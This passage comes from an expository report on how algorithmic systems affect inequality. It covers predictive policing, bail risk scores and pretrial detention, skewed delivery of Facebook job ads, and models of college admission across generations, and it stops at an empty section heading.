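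Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents increased, probably because officers have more discretion over whom to stop. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violence because arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents apparently because arrests of Black people rose. A system that uses only burglary reports could therefore correct itself to some extent, while one that includes traffic offences could reinforce itself. People living near the boxes may benefit from lower crime even as the racial gap in arrests widens.

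### Crimes that nobody reports

Relying on victims' reports creates another problem, because people in some areas report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 and residents report 50%. The police would have 20 records from the first district and 30 from the second, so they would send more patrols to the second even though it had fewer robberies.

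Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated crimes to match how often people in each of 19 districts had been victims, removed the unreported ones, and trained an algorithm like PredPol's on the rest. Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting. This can happen without feedback, and Ensign and colleagues' method wouldn't prevent it, because the correction adjusts only the crimes that officers discover.

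The neglected districts may not be those with the most minority residents. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations of offender and victim. But police conduct can change how much people report. Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee, where residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls after the press reported that officers had beaten Frank Jude. Black neighbourhoods accounted for just over half of the drop. Software that relied on those calls would have underestimated crime because residents who had lost trust in the police were calling less.

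*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for such disparities by comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This method can flag an unusual pattern but can't measure how many crimes are missing from the records.

### Simulations of Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hotspot maps, which show where past crimes cluster. The study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported crimes. The table shows how often inequality grew over time.

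| Method | Patrols became less equal between neighbourhoods | Racial gap in patrols relative to crime grew |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 of 8 scenarios | 6 of 8 |
| Hotspot map of the past month | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hotspot map using at least a year of records | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol still had the smallest average racial gap, relative to crime, in six of the eight scenarios, so a city that replaced it with hotspot maps might not become fairer, at least within 300 days. But PredPol's gaps usually grew faster and could later become larger than the others.

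The direction of the bias depended on which crime records were used. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol increasingly directed patrols to Black neighbourhoods. With records of all crimes, it shifted patrols towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The racial gap in patrols shrank only when patrols were moving away from the group that had more of them at the start, and it might have grown again in the other direction. As with résumé screeners, biases that change direction would partly cancel out over time.

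The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so it can't correct for past bias in them. It also assumes that residents report 40% of crimes everywhere and that patrols deter nobody. These assumptions leave out the unequal reporting in Bogotá and the deterrence that Jabri measured.

### Systems still in use

PredPol is no longer on the market. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, was still selling patrol-planning software called ResourceRouter in 2025. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018. The Markup reported in 2021 that the companies that make such systems had not released their raw data, so outsiders can rarely check how the systems perform.

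### From patrols to lifetime income

None of these studies tracks the later earnings of people who live in heavily patrolled places. *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth* (Legewie and Fagan, 2019) provides some of the best evidence on schooling. It examines a New York programme that sent large numbers of extra officers to selected high-crime areas. Using records on more than 250,000 children aged 9 to 15, Legewie and Fagan compared changes in test scores as the programme reached different areas at different times. Scores fell among Black boys, with larger effects at older ages, but there was no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students.

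An arrest can also make it harder to find work, even without a conviction. In *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Uggen and colleagues sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. Employers were about 4 percentage points less likely to call back the man who reported an arrest for disorderly conduct. But *The Effect of Arrests on the Employment and Earnings of Young Men* (Grogger, 1995) found moderate and fairly short-lived effects on earnings. Detention after an arrest may do further damage.

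These effects can't simply be added to the policing models. The New York programme was a sustained surge of officers, whereas PredPol advised police to spend about six minutes an hour in each box, and the boxes could change every shift. In Los Angeles, the algorithm seems to have changed where arrests happened more than it increased their number. The larger risk to lifetime income may come from repeated stops of teenagers in the same neighbourhoods, since a boy who falls behind at school could earn less for decades even if he is never arrested.

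## Bail decisions, risk scores and later earnings

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The hearing often lasts only a few minutes. Many judges set bail, a sum that defendants forfeit if they miss court, and those who can't pay the deposit (typically 10%) stay in jail. In many places the judge also sees a computerised score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or get arrested again. Chance often determines which judge a defendant faces, so researchers can measure how a stricter decision affects someone's income years later.

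### Strict and lenient judges

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) linked about 421,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami to tax records. Philadelphia's six bail judges rotated through morning, afternoon and night shifts, and each defendant got the judge on duty. In Miami the researchers used only weekend cases, which about 60 judges shared. Strict and lenient judges saw defendants with similar charges, criminal records and past earnings, and different judges handled the later trials.

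Suppose a lenient judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 50. If the strict judge's defendants end up with 1.4 more convictions per 100, the extra convictions must come from the ten people whom only the lenient judge would have released. Detention therefore raised their chance of conviction by 14 percentage points. This reasoning assumes that the strict judge would also detain everyone the lenient judge detains. Dobbie and colleagues found similar results when they allowed a judge's leniency to vary with the type of crime, which suggests that violations of this assumption don't matter much.

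About 13% of defendants were marginal in this sense, and they faced mostly minor, non-violent charges. The table shows how detention affected them. "Detention" here means still being in jail three days after the bail hearing.

| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14.0 | 4.2 |
| Pleaded guilty | +10.8 | 5.2 |
| Missed a court hearing (Philadelphia only) | −15.6 | 4.6 |
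| New arrest before the case ended | −18.9 | 4.2 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12.1 | 5.5 |
| Any new arrest within two years | −1.5 | 6.3 |
| Had a formal job three to four years later | −9.4 | 5.7 |
| Received a tax credit for low earners three to four years later | −10.5 | 4.9 |

The increase in convictions is the best-established harm. A defendant jailed on a minor charge can often plead guilty and leave at once with a sentence of "time served", whereas fighting the charge means waiting in jail. Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, found that merely setting money bail raised convictions in Philadelphia by 6 percentage points. Detention prevented arrests while the case was open, but a rise in arrests afterwards roughly cancelled this out.

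The employment result is much less certain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 2. If detention had no effect on employment, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about one time in ten. In the example above, a 9.4-point effect on ten of every 100 defendants amounts to less than one lost job, which is hard to detect even with this much data. A simpler comparison, which adjusts for defendants' charges, records and past incomes, gives a loss of 3.1 points with a standard error of 0.2. That estimate is more precise, but it may be biased if judges noticed things that aren't in the data.

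Dobbie, Goldin and Yang described the evidence on employment as "suggestive" in their 2016 working paper. They dropped the word from the published abstract, but it still seems accurate.

Criminal records are the most likely link between detention and work. By the third and fourth years, detention's entire effect on employment came from a fall in the number of people who had both a job and no conviction. The effects seemed larger for people without an offence in the previous year, who had more to lose from a first conviction, although the difference could be due to chance.

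### How three days become $29,000

Dobbie and Yang (2021) used these results to estimate the lifetime cost of detention. Three to four years after the hearing, marginal defendants who had been detained earned $948 a year less than those who had been released. They also received $293 less in unemployment insurance and $209 less from the tax credit, for a total loss of $1,450 a year. Dobbie and Yang arrived at a lifetime cost of $29,000 by assuming that the percentage loss would stay the same throughout a person's working life and discounting future income by 3% a year back to age 34, the average age in the sample.

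This equals a loss of $1,450 every year for 31 years, but the tax records cover only four. In the first two of those years, the estimates for the same three sources of income actually favour the detained group by $284 a year. The four measured years therefore add up to a loss of about $2,100 after discounting, and the assumption about persistence supplies the other 93%. Other assumptions give very different totals:

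| How the $1,450 annual loss develops | Lifetime loss |
|---|---|
| Stays the same for 31 years | $29,000 |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | $11,000 |
| Stays the same for six years, then disappears | $7,900 |
| Shrinks by 20% a year | $6,300 |

At the European bank, the income loss from a refused loan began to fade in the sixth year. A criminal record may do longer-lasting damage, since it can come up in every job application. In the published discussion of the estimate, the economist Steven Davis suggested that the harm could accumulate as people miss out on education and work experience. If so, the loss could grow with age, and the $29,000 estimate would be too low.

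The annual figure is also uncertain, because none of its three parts is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The standard error on earnings is $1,128, so even if the loss lasts for life, the 95% interval for lifetime earnings runs from a loss of $63,000 to a gain of $25,000. Total household income was only $181 a year lower after detention, with a standard error of $1,883.

The $29,000 is the difference between marginal defendants released within three days and those held longer, who spent on average about 14 more days in jail before their cases ended. In a conference draft, Dobbie and Yang understate this gap in jail time by describing the $29,000 as the cost of "just three days" in jail.

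### Who bears the loss

Miller, in *Comments and Discussion*, does not dispute the $29,000 but asks why employers react so strongly to a conviction that depended partly on which judge was working that day. Employers cannot learn from such a conviction how good a worker someone is, so he concludes that they must care about the conviction itself, probably because they fear lawsuits if an employee with a record harms someone. If he is right, changing the liability rules could make the loss less persistent.

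That conclusion may be too strong. As Miller acknowledges, employers can't tell which convictions were due to luck, so they may judge every applicant with a record by the average for that group, which is statistical discrimination. US employers largely ignored old bankruptcies, so they may also believe that a conviction is a better predictor of someone's work than an unpaid debt.

Miller also questions Dobbie and Yang's finding that counties where detention rates rose by 10 points more between 2000 and 2009 had a 1.4-point larger rise in poverty among people aged 25 to 44. He points out that judges may set easier bail for people with jobs, and that counties which detain more people may also be harsher in other ways. The study covered only 24 counties. In the same discussion, Justin Wolfers calculated that the corresponding employment results imply that abolishing cash bail would increase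 employment by an amount comparable to the jobs lost in the 2008 financial crisis, which is hard to believe.

The evidence on the next generation is weaker still. After adjusting for other differences, Dobbie and Yang found that children from poorer families ended up about 0.7 percentiles lower in the income distribution in counties where the 1990 detention rate was 10 points higher. Without the adjustments, higher detention rates were associated with slightly higher positions in the income distribution for these children.

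Wolfers argues that the economy as a whole loses at most what the affected individuals lose, and possibly close to nothing, because an employer who turns down someone with a record will usually hire somebody else. Inequality could still grow if the people who lose jobs come mainly from one group and their replacements from another. Wolfers's estimate that Black Americans are twelve times as likely as white Americans to be in pretrial detention is probably too high, because he seems to have compared detainees in 75 large urban counties with the population of the whole country. But the true ratio must still be well above one.

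### Judges and algorithms compared

A risk score could reduce these losses if it helped judges to detain fewer people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City arrests to predict who would miss court. Nobody knows whether a defendant in jail would have turned up, which is known as the selective labels problem. So they started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, until it had detained as many people as a stricter judge. They then compared its results with the stricter judge's.

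In one simulation, the algorithm could cut missed hearings by up to 25% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 42% without more missed hearings. For defendants' later earnings, the choice between these two uses matters more than the algorithm's accuracy, because only the second would reduce the number of people in jail.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate how many Black and white defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. About two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between defendants who posed the same risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the same method to a machine-learning algorithm that did not use race. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage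 points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

For a rough idea of the initial bias, b, suppose that judges detain an extra four in every 100 Black defendants because of race. In Philadelphia and Miami, Black defendants were about 4 percentage points less likely to be released than white defendants with similar charges, records and incomes. If each of the four loses $1,450 a year, the average loss is $58 per Black defendant, or just under 1% of what defendants in the sample earned. Some of the gap in release rates may reflect differences the researchers couldn't see. But someone arrested repeatedly faces the same bias each time.

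### When judges ignore the score

The simulated gains depend on judges following the algorithm's recommendations. In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score and told them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose, so Kentucky got neither of the improvements in the New York simulation.

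Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant with the same risk level. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often than judges elsewhere. A score that treated everyone identically could therefore widen the racial gap in bail decisions.

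More recent studies also find that judges make limited use of scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a Wisconsin trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw the score in each case. Seeing it made little difference overall. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although overrides can be justified when a judge has information the algorithm lacks.

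A simple rule can change bail outcomes far more than a risk score can. Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme raised the share of eligible defendants released without money bail by 50 percentage points, more than tripling it.

### From detention to a higher score

Detention could feed back into later bail decisions through the criminal record. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will have a conviction on file at the next arrest, which can raise the risk score and make another detention more likely.

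The Public Safety Assessment, a score that at least 39 US jurisdictions had adopted by 2021, shows how this could work. It rates the risk of a new arrest on a scale of 0 to 13 points and the risk of missing court on a scale of 0 to 7. A first conviction permanently adds one point to each. A first missed hearing adds one point to the new-arrest scale and two to the missed-court scale, but one point on each scale expires after two years. Detention therefore raises the scores by leading to more convictions and lowers them by leading to fewer missed hearings.

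Among people without an offence in the previous year, detention raised convictions by 18.8 percentage points and reduced missed hearings by 14.1. If their records would otherwise have been clean, detaining 100 of them would change their combined points as follows:

| Scale | In the first two years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | +5 | +19 |
| Missing court | −9 | +5 |

Detention might therefore barely change the score at first, or even lower it, because people who are released can miss hearings. It might then raise the score once those missed hearings count for less. The average changes are small, but each of the 19 people with a conviction they would otherwise have avoided gets a full extra point. People who already have a long record would see little change, since another conviction adds nothing to most parts of the score.

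Human judges also respond to criminal records. In Philadelphia and Miami, defendants with an offence in the past year were 15.5 percentage points less likely to be released than similar defendants without one. If a conviction had the same effect as a recent offence, the 14-point rise in convictions would increase the chance of detention after the next arrest by about 2 points. This resembles the small effect of one loan refusal on the next in South Africa. Losing a job would add even less, because defendants with jobs were only 2.5 points more likely to be released.

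No study appears to have followed defendants through the whole loop, from detention to conviction to a higher risk score to another detention. Researchers have measured the effect of detention on convictions and later arrests, and a conviction raises the next score by design. The Kentucky and Wisconsin results suggest that a higher score may have little effect on detention. Philadelphia's court records could allow a more direct test, because they contain almost twice as many cases as people. Researchers could check whether defendants who happened to get a strict judge at one arrest were more likely to stay in jail after the next.

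## Job advertisements shown to some groups and not others

Social media companies choose who sees each job advertisement, so they can influence who applies before screening software has any résumés to rank. Unlike a rejected applicant, someone who never sees the advertisement may not know that the job existed, and the employer has no record of her.

### How an advertisement reaches people

An advertiser on Facebook supplies a picture and some text, sets a budget, and describes its audience, such as all adults in the United States. It also picks an objective, for example as many clicks as possible. Meta, which owns Facebook, then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts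 in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta ranks the ads:

**total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score**

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the ad's content. Meta also usually sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget.

A job ad can miss women even if nobody wants to exclude them. Suppose an employer's ad is worth $5 per thousand views in the auction, whoever sees it, while a clothes shop's ad is worth $6 for women and $4 for men. The job ad wins every auction to reach men and loses every auction to reach women. Or suppose Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click on the job ad. At the same bid per click, the ad is worth twice as much in an auction to reach a man, so it wins more often when the viewer is a man.

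### When women's attention costs more

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested an ad offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths). They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries for a small careers website, targeting all men and women over 18.

| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra views by men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747,000 | 650,000 | 15% |
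| 25–34 | 663,000 | 496,000 | 34% |
| 35–44 | 412,000 | 284,000 | 45% |
| 45–54 | 308,000 | 225,000 | 37% |
| 55–64 | 210,000 | 176,000 | 19% |
| 65 and over | 192,000 | 153,000 | 25% |
| All | 2,532,000 | 1,984,000 | 28% |

Women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it than men were (0.167% compared with 0.131%, averaged across campaigns), so Facebook had no reason to expect less interest from them. Women also used Facebook more actively than men. The number of women the ad reached was not clearly related to how equal a country's schools and labour market were.

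The remaining explanation was the price of advertising to women. Facebook's average suggested bid was 45 cents per click, and it advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women than for men. The difference was larger for women aged 25 to 44. This may be because women who click on ads are more likely than men who click to put something in their shopping basket, as data from one online retailer showed.

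Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive, because they couldn't observe the auctions. An experiment in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) makes it more convincing. The researchers ran identical Facebook ads with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, so a small budget alone can reduce the share of women in an ad's audience.

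Price may matter less on other platforms. Lambrecht and Tucker's ad also reached more men on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, 86% of views went to men, who were twice as likely as women to click, so predicted clicks may have added to the skew. On Twitter, the campaign paid 59 cents per thousand views by women and 71 cents by men. These figures are hard to reconcile with women being more expensive to reach, although Twitter charged for responses, not views.

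Women saw the ad on Facebook less often than men did, but they clicked at a higher rate, so they made almost as many clicks in total (3,507, compared with 3,570 by men). If views had been split evenly and women's click rate had stayed the same, women would have made about 14% more clicks than they did.

### Changing only the picture or the job

Ali and colleagues also tested how an ad's content affects who sees it. They ran one ad for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics, with the same target audience and budget. Over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. When the ads had a blank image and no text, those shares fell to 48% and 60%. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored the skew.

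The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US adults, those with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached an audience that was 58% men, compared with 44% for stereotypically female subjects. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images and predicted who would be interested.

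Ali and colleagues advertised eleven occupations to the same target audience at the same time, using five pictures for each. About 90% of the people shown the lumberjack ads were men, and over 70% were white. The supermarket cashier ads were shown to an audience that was 85% women, and the taxi driver ads to one that was 75% Black. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all eleven jobs.

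### Jobs that need the same qualifications

If Meta shows lumberjack ads mostly to men, it could argue that few women have experience as lumberjacks. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addresses this objection by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but tend to employ different shares of women.

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
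|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (18% in the industry) | A jeweller (62% in the industry) |

Someone who can deliver pizzas can also deliver groceries, so if a platform considered only qualifications, ads for the two jobs should reach about the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran each of three pairs of ads three times on each platform. On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly in all nine tests, in the same direction as the workforces. On LinkedIn, they differed significantly in only one test, and the result was barely significant. Chance alone would produce at least one significant difference in nine tests about 37% of the time. But LinkedIn hid the locations that the researchers needed to infer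 the sex of about a third or more of the viewers, so they could have missed a small skew.

This control matters in law because US employers are allowed to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires, and a platform might use that as a defence. It also matters for incomes, because people who miss an ad may lose a real opportunity if they could do the job, but lose very little if they couldn't.

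However, the control doesn't account for differences in interest. Women might be more likely to click on a Netflix ad because they like Netflix, so Facebook's predictions could be accurate. Even then, fewer women would hear about the Nvidia job. When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to respond, the skew shrank but was still significant in at least two of the three tests for each job.

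### From past clicks to future delivery

If women have clicked less on ads for a certain kind of job, a platform may show them fewer such ads. Fewer women then apply, and the job continues to look like one that interests men.

The Facebook experiments show that this loop doesn't need any clicks on the ad itself. The audiences for the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads were skewed from the start. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, though click rates did not change significantly. Facebook must have relied on patterns from earlier data. Any feedback would build up across many ads over months or years, but these experiments lasted about a day or less and did not measure it.

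The feedback loop in job advertising may be weaker than the one in predictive policing. Suppose 900 men and 100 women see an ad, and 2% of each group click, giving 18 clicks from men and two from women. Showing the ad to more men does not in itself raise a platform's estimate of their click rate, whereas sending more patrols to an area raises the count of recorded crimes that some police software relies on. The platform's estimate for women will be noisier, though, because it comes from only 100 people. This is closer to the problem of hiring software that has data on few hires from a small group.

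Job ads could also create a slower feedback loop. If ads affect who gets hired, they also affect which jobs people associate with men or women, and so which ads the next generation clicks on. This loop would add an unknown amount to k, the feedback strength in the recurrence.

### Meta's system for evening out delivery

By 2019, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Such rules prevent deliberate exclusion but leave the auction unchanged. They can also block a simple way to balance an audience, which is to run separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried this, but Facebook rejected the ads because it didn't allow employment ads aimed at only one sex.

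A settlement with the US Justice Department in June 2022 went further, but it covered only housing ads. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and built the Variance Reduction System. While an ad runs, the system compares each group's share of the ad's views with its share of all ad views in the target audience over the previous 30 days. It then raises or lowers bids to bring the two shares closer. If women account for 50% of all ad views in the target audience but 60% of the ad's views, the variance is 10%. Meta had to keep the variance by gender at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81% of them.

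In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system, using 36 pairs of $20 ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance was mostly small even without the system, so the study provides less evidence about gender.

On average, however, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with Meta's system on, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, so narrowing the gap did not help either group. The researchers also tried dividing the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss of reach was avoidable.

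The settlement's targets are also based on total views rather than the number of people who see an ad. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the gender variance is zero.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without binding targets, and its effect there appears weaker. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's views without the system, 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled it as housing, and 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit. The test used just one ad, which wasn't for a job, and ran it three times.

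When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the targets since.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have ruled on job ads. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran test ads in six countries and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the institute said Meta must revise the algorithm, KVIA reported.

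France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither decision is a court judgment, but both treat unequal delivery as discrimination even if nobody intended it, much like the disparate-impact claims that the US government is now trying to restrict.

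### From an unseen advertisement to a smaller income

No known study follows people from the ads they didn't see to the wages they later earned. Lambrecht and Tucker's data stop at clicks. To estimate the loss, researchers would need to measure each step in a chain:

**annual loss = ads missed × chance of applying after seeing one × chance of getting the job after applying × extra pay in that job**

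Suppose a woman misses 1,000 views a year of ads for better-paid jobs. Assume that 0.167% of views lead to a click, as in the STEM campaign, that one click in ten leads to an application, and that one application in 20 leads to a job paying $5,000 more than she would otherwise earn. The missed views then cost her about $42 a year, or 4 cents each. That is 0.1% of a $40,000 income, far below the 2% used for b in the first section. Apart from the click rate, the numbers in this example are invented.

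The true loss could easily be smaller. People also hear about jobs from friends, recruiters and job sites, and if half of those who would have applied after seeing the ad find the vacancy anyway, the loss halves. Skews in different directions can also offset each other. Women saw more ads for cashiers and fewer for lumberjacks, so the effect on their incomes depends on what each job pays.

The loss could also be larger. If each better job lasts ten years and she misses as many ads every year, the annual loss grows to about $420, or 1% of her income. If a man gets each job instead, his gain widens the gap further. A career ad might also influence what a student chooses to study, which could affect her pay in every later job. Detecting an effect of 0.1% a year would take a very large experiment, and the platforms hold most of the data on who saw which ads.

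## Scarce college places across generations

Missing out on a college place can lower someone's income for life and give her children a worse start, whereas missing a job advertisement may cost her only a few dollars a year. Several models describe how such losses pass from parents to children. Their main example is college admission, but the reasoning applies to any scarce opportunity that improves a family's position, such as a prestigious internship.

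### Why a planner might prefer the poorer applicant

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, imagine a planner who chooses which applicants get into college in each generation. The planner doesn't care about inequality and only wants as many students as possible to succeed, with later generations counting for somewhat less. Families are either poorer or richer. Children's abilities range evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the planner can see them. An applicant's chance of succeeding at college is

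**σ × ability, plus τ if her family is richer**

Here σ is how much ability matters and τ is the head start that money gives. A poorer student who succeeds moves her family into the richer group, so her child gets the head start.

Suppose σ is 0.6 and τ is 0.3. There are 10,000 families, half of them poorer, and 4,000 college places in each of two generations. In the first generation, the planner can admit everyone whose chance of success is above 51%, or set the cutoff at 48% for poorer applicants and 54% for richer ones. In the second generation, the planner uses a single cutoff either way, because no later generation can benefit.

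| | One cutoff | Lower cutoff for poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Places for poorer applicants | 750 | 1,000 |
| Places for richer applicants | 3,250 | 3,000 |
| Successful students, first generation | 2,708 | 2,700 |
| Families that move up | 416 | 540 |
| Successful students, second generation | 2,756 | 2,770 |
| Total | 5,464 | 5,470 |

The lower cutoff produces eight fewer successes at first and 14 more later. Each extra family that moves up adds only about 0.11 successes in the next generation, because some of the children won't get a place and those who do take places from other applicants. Admitting a poorer applicant with a 50% chance of succeeding therefore adds an average of about 0.56 successes over two generations (0.50 × 1.11). The planner would choose her over a richer applicant with a 54% chance.

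Even with this preference, a poorer applicant needs an ability of 0.8 to get in, while a richer one needs only 0.4. Heidari and Kleinberg point out that their planner never chooses a poorer applicant over a richer one with greater ability.

The total gain in this example is only about 0.1%, so efficiency alone is a weak reason to adopt the preference. But a planner who also cared about inequality could give poorer applicants a third more places without reducing the total.

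If the generations continue forever, the planner keeps the preference until the poorer group's share of the population falls to

**1 − (ασ / 2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ / (1 − γ)))**

where α is the share of the population that gets a place and γ is the weight on each generation relative to the one before. If the result is negative, the preference is permanent. The formula also has an upper limit of 1 − α, which doesn't matter here. The table keeps σ and τ as before and starts with half of families poorer.

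| Share who get a place | Weight on the next generation | Best policy for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | Permanent preference, and the poorer group shrinks towards zero |
| 40% | 0.5 | Preference until 9% of families are poorer |
| 20% | 0.8 | Preference until 43% of families are poorer |
| 20% | 0.5 | No preference |

When the preference is temporary, families who are still poor when it ends stay poor. Even their most able children have only a 60% chance of succeeding, and by then there are enough richer applicants with better chances to fill every place, so the planner stops admitting poorer applicants altogether.

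These results assume that families don't tend to slip back into poverty. Heidari and Kleinberg also simulated a society in which richer families lose their position more easily than poorer ones gain it by other routes. In that society, the planner must make the preference permanent to keep any improvement. If the poorer group is very large, the planner settles for a small improvement, because a bigger one would sacrifice too many successes today.

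### A tipping point between two equally talented groups

The university in Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* doesn't plan ahead and can't observe talent directly. It sees a test score that mixes talent with wealth, since richer families can pay for test preparation. It may also want wealthy students, for their tuition fees or later donations. The model measures a group's average wealth on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets it equal to the share of the group's previous generation that got in:

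**next average wealth = 1 − Φ(K × (cutoff − w × average wealth))**

Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and w is the weight the university gives to wealth when judging applicants. K is larger when the test is a worse guide to what the university wants.

The next table applies this formula to two groups with the same distribution of talent. The settings come from an example in the paper, but the starting points are new.

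| Generation | Average wealth, group A | Average wealth, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Eventually | 0.98 | 0.003 |

The tipping point is about 0.61, so an initial difference of 0.03 determines which group ends up rich. The university in this example gives wealth a weight of 90%, but the test measures almost only talent, so the university guesses an applicant's wealth mostly from her group's average. This statistical discrimination sustains itself, much as employers' beliefs about training can.

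If the university cared only about talent, the groups would be equally wealthy after one generation, because it would require higher scores from the richer group to offset their head start. Surprisingly, a test that measured wealth better would also help. If the test gave talent and wealth the same weights as the university does, both groups would settle at 0.47, because the university could recognise the well-off members of group B and would rely less on the group's average. Acharya and colleagues still prefer that universities care less about wealth, for instance by ending preferences for the children of alumni.

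Admitting more students also helps. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the tipping point to 0.39, and both groups in the table would become rich. A direct payment to group B could also work, but delay makes it expensive. Raising average wealth by 0.02 would be enough at the start, but five generations later the payment would have to raise it by 0.36. Acharya and colleagues find that one large payment is often cheaper in the long run than a series of small ones, unless the funder cares little about the future.

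In the main version of this model, the university can admit everyone above its cutoff, so one group's gain takes no places from the other. If the number of places were fixed, the two groups could not both reach 0.98.

### Identical groups that drift apart by chance

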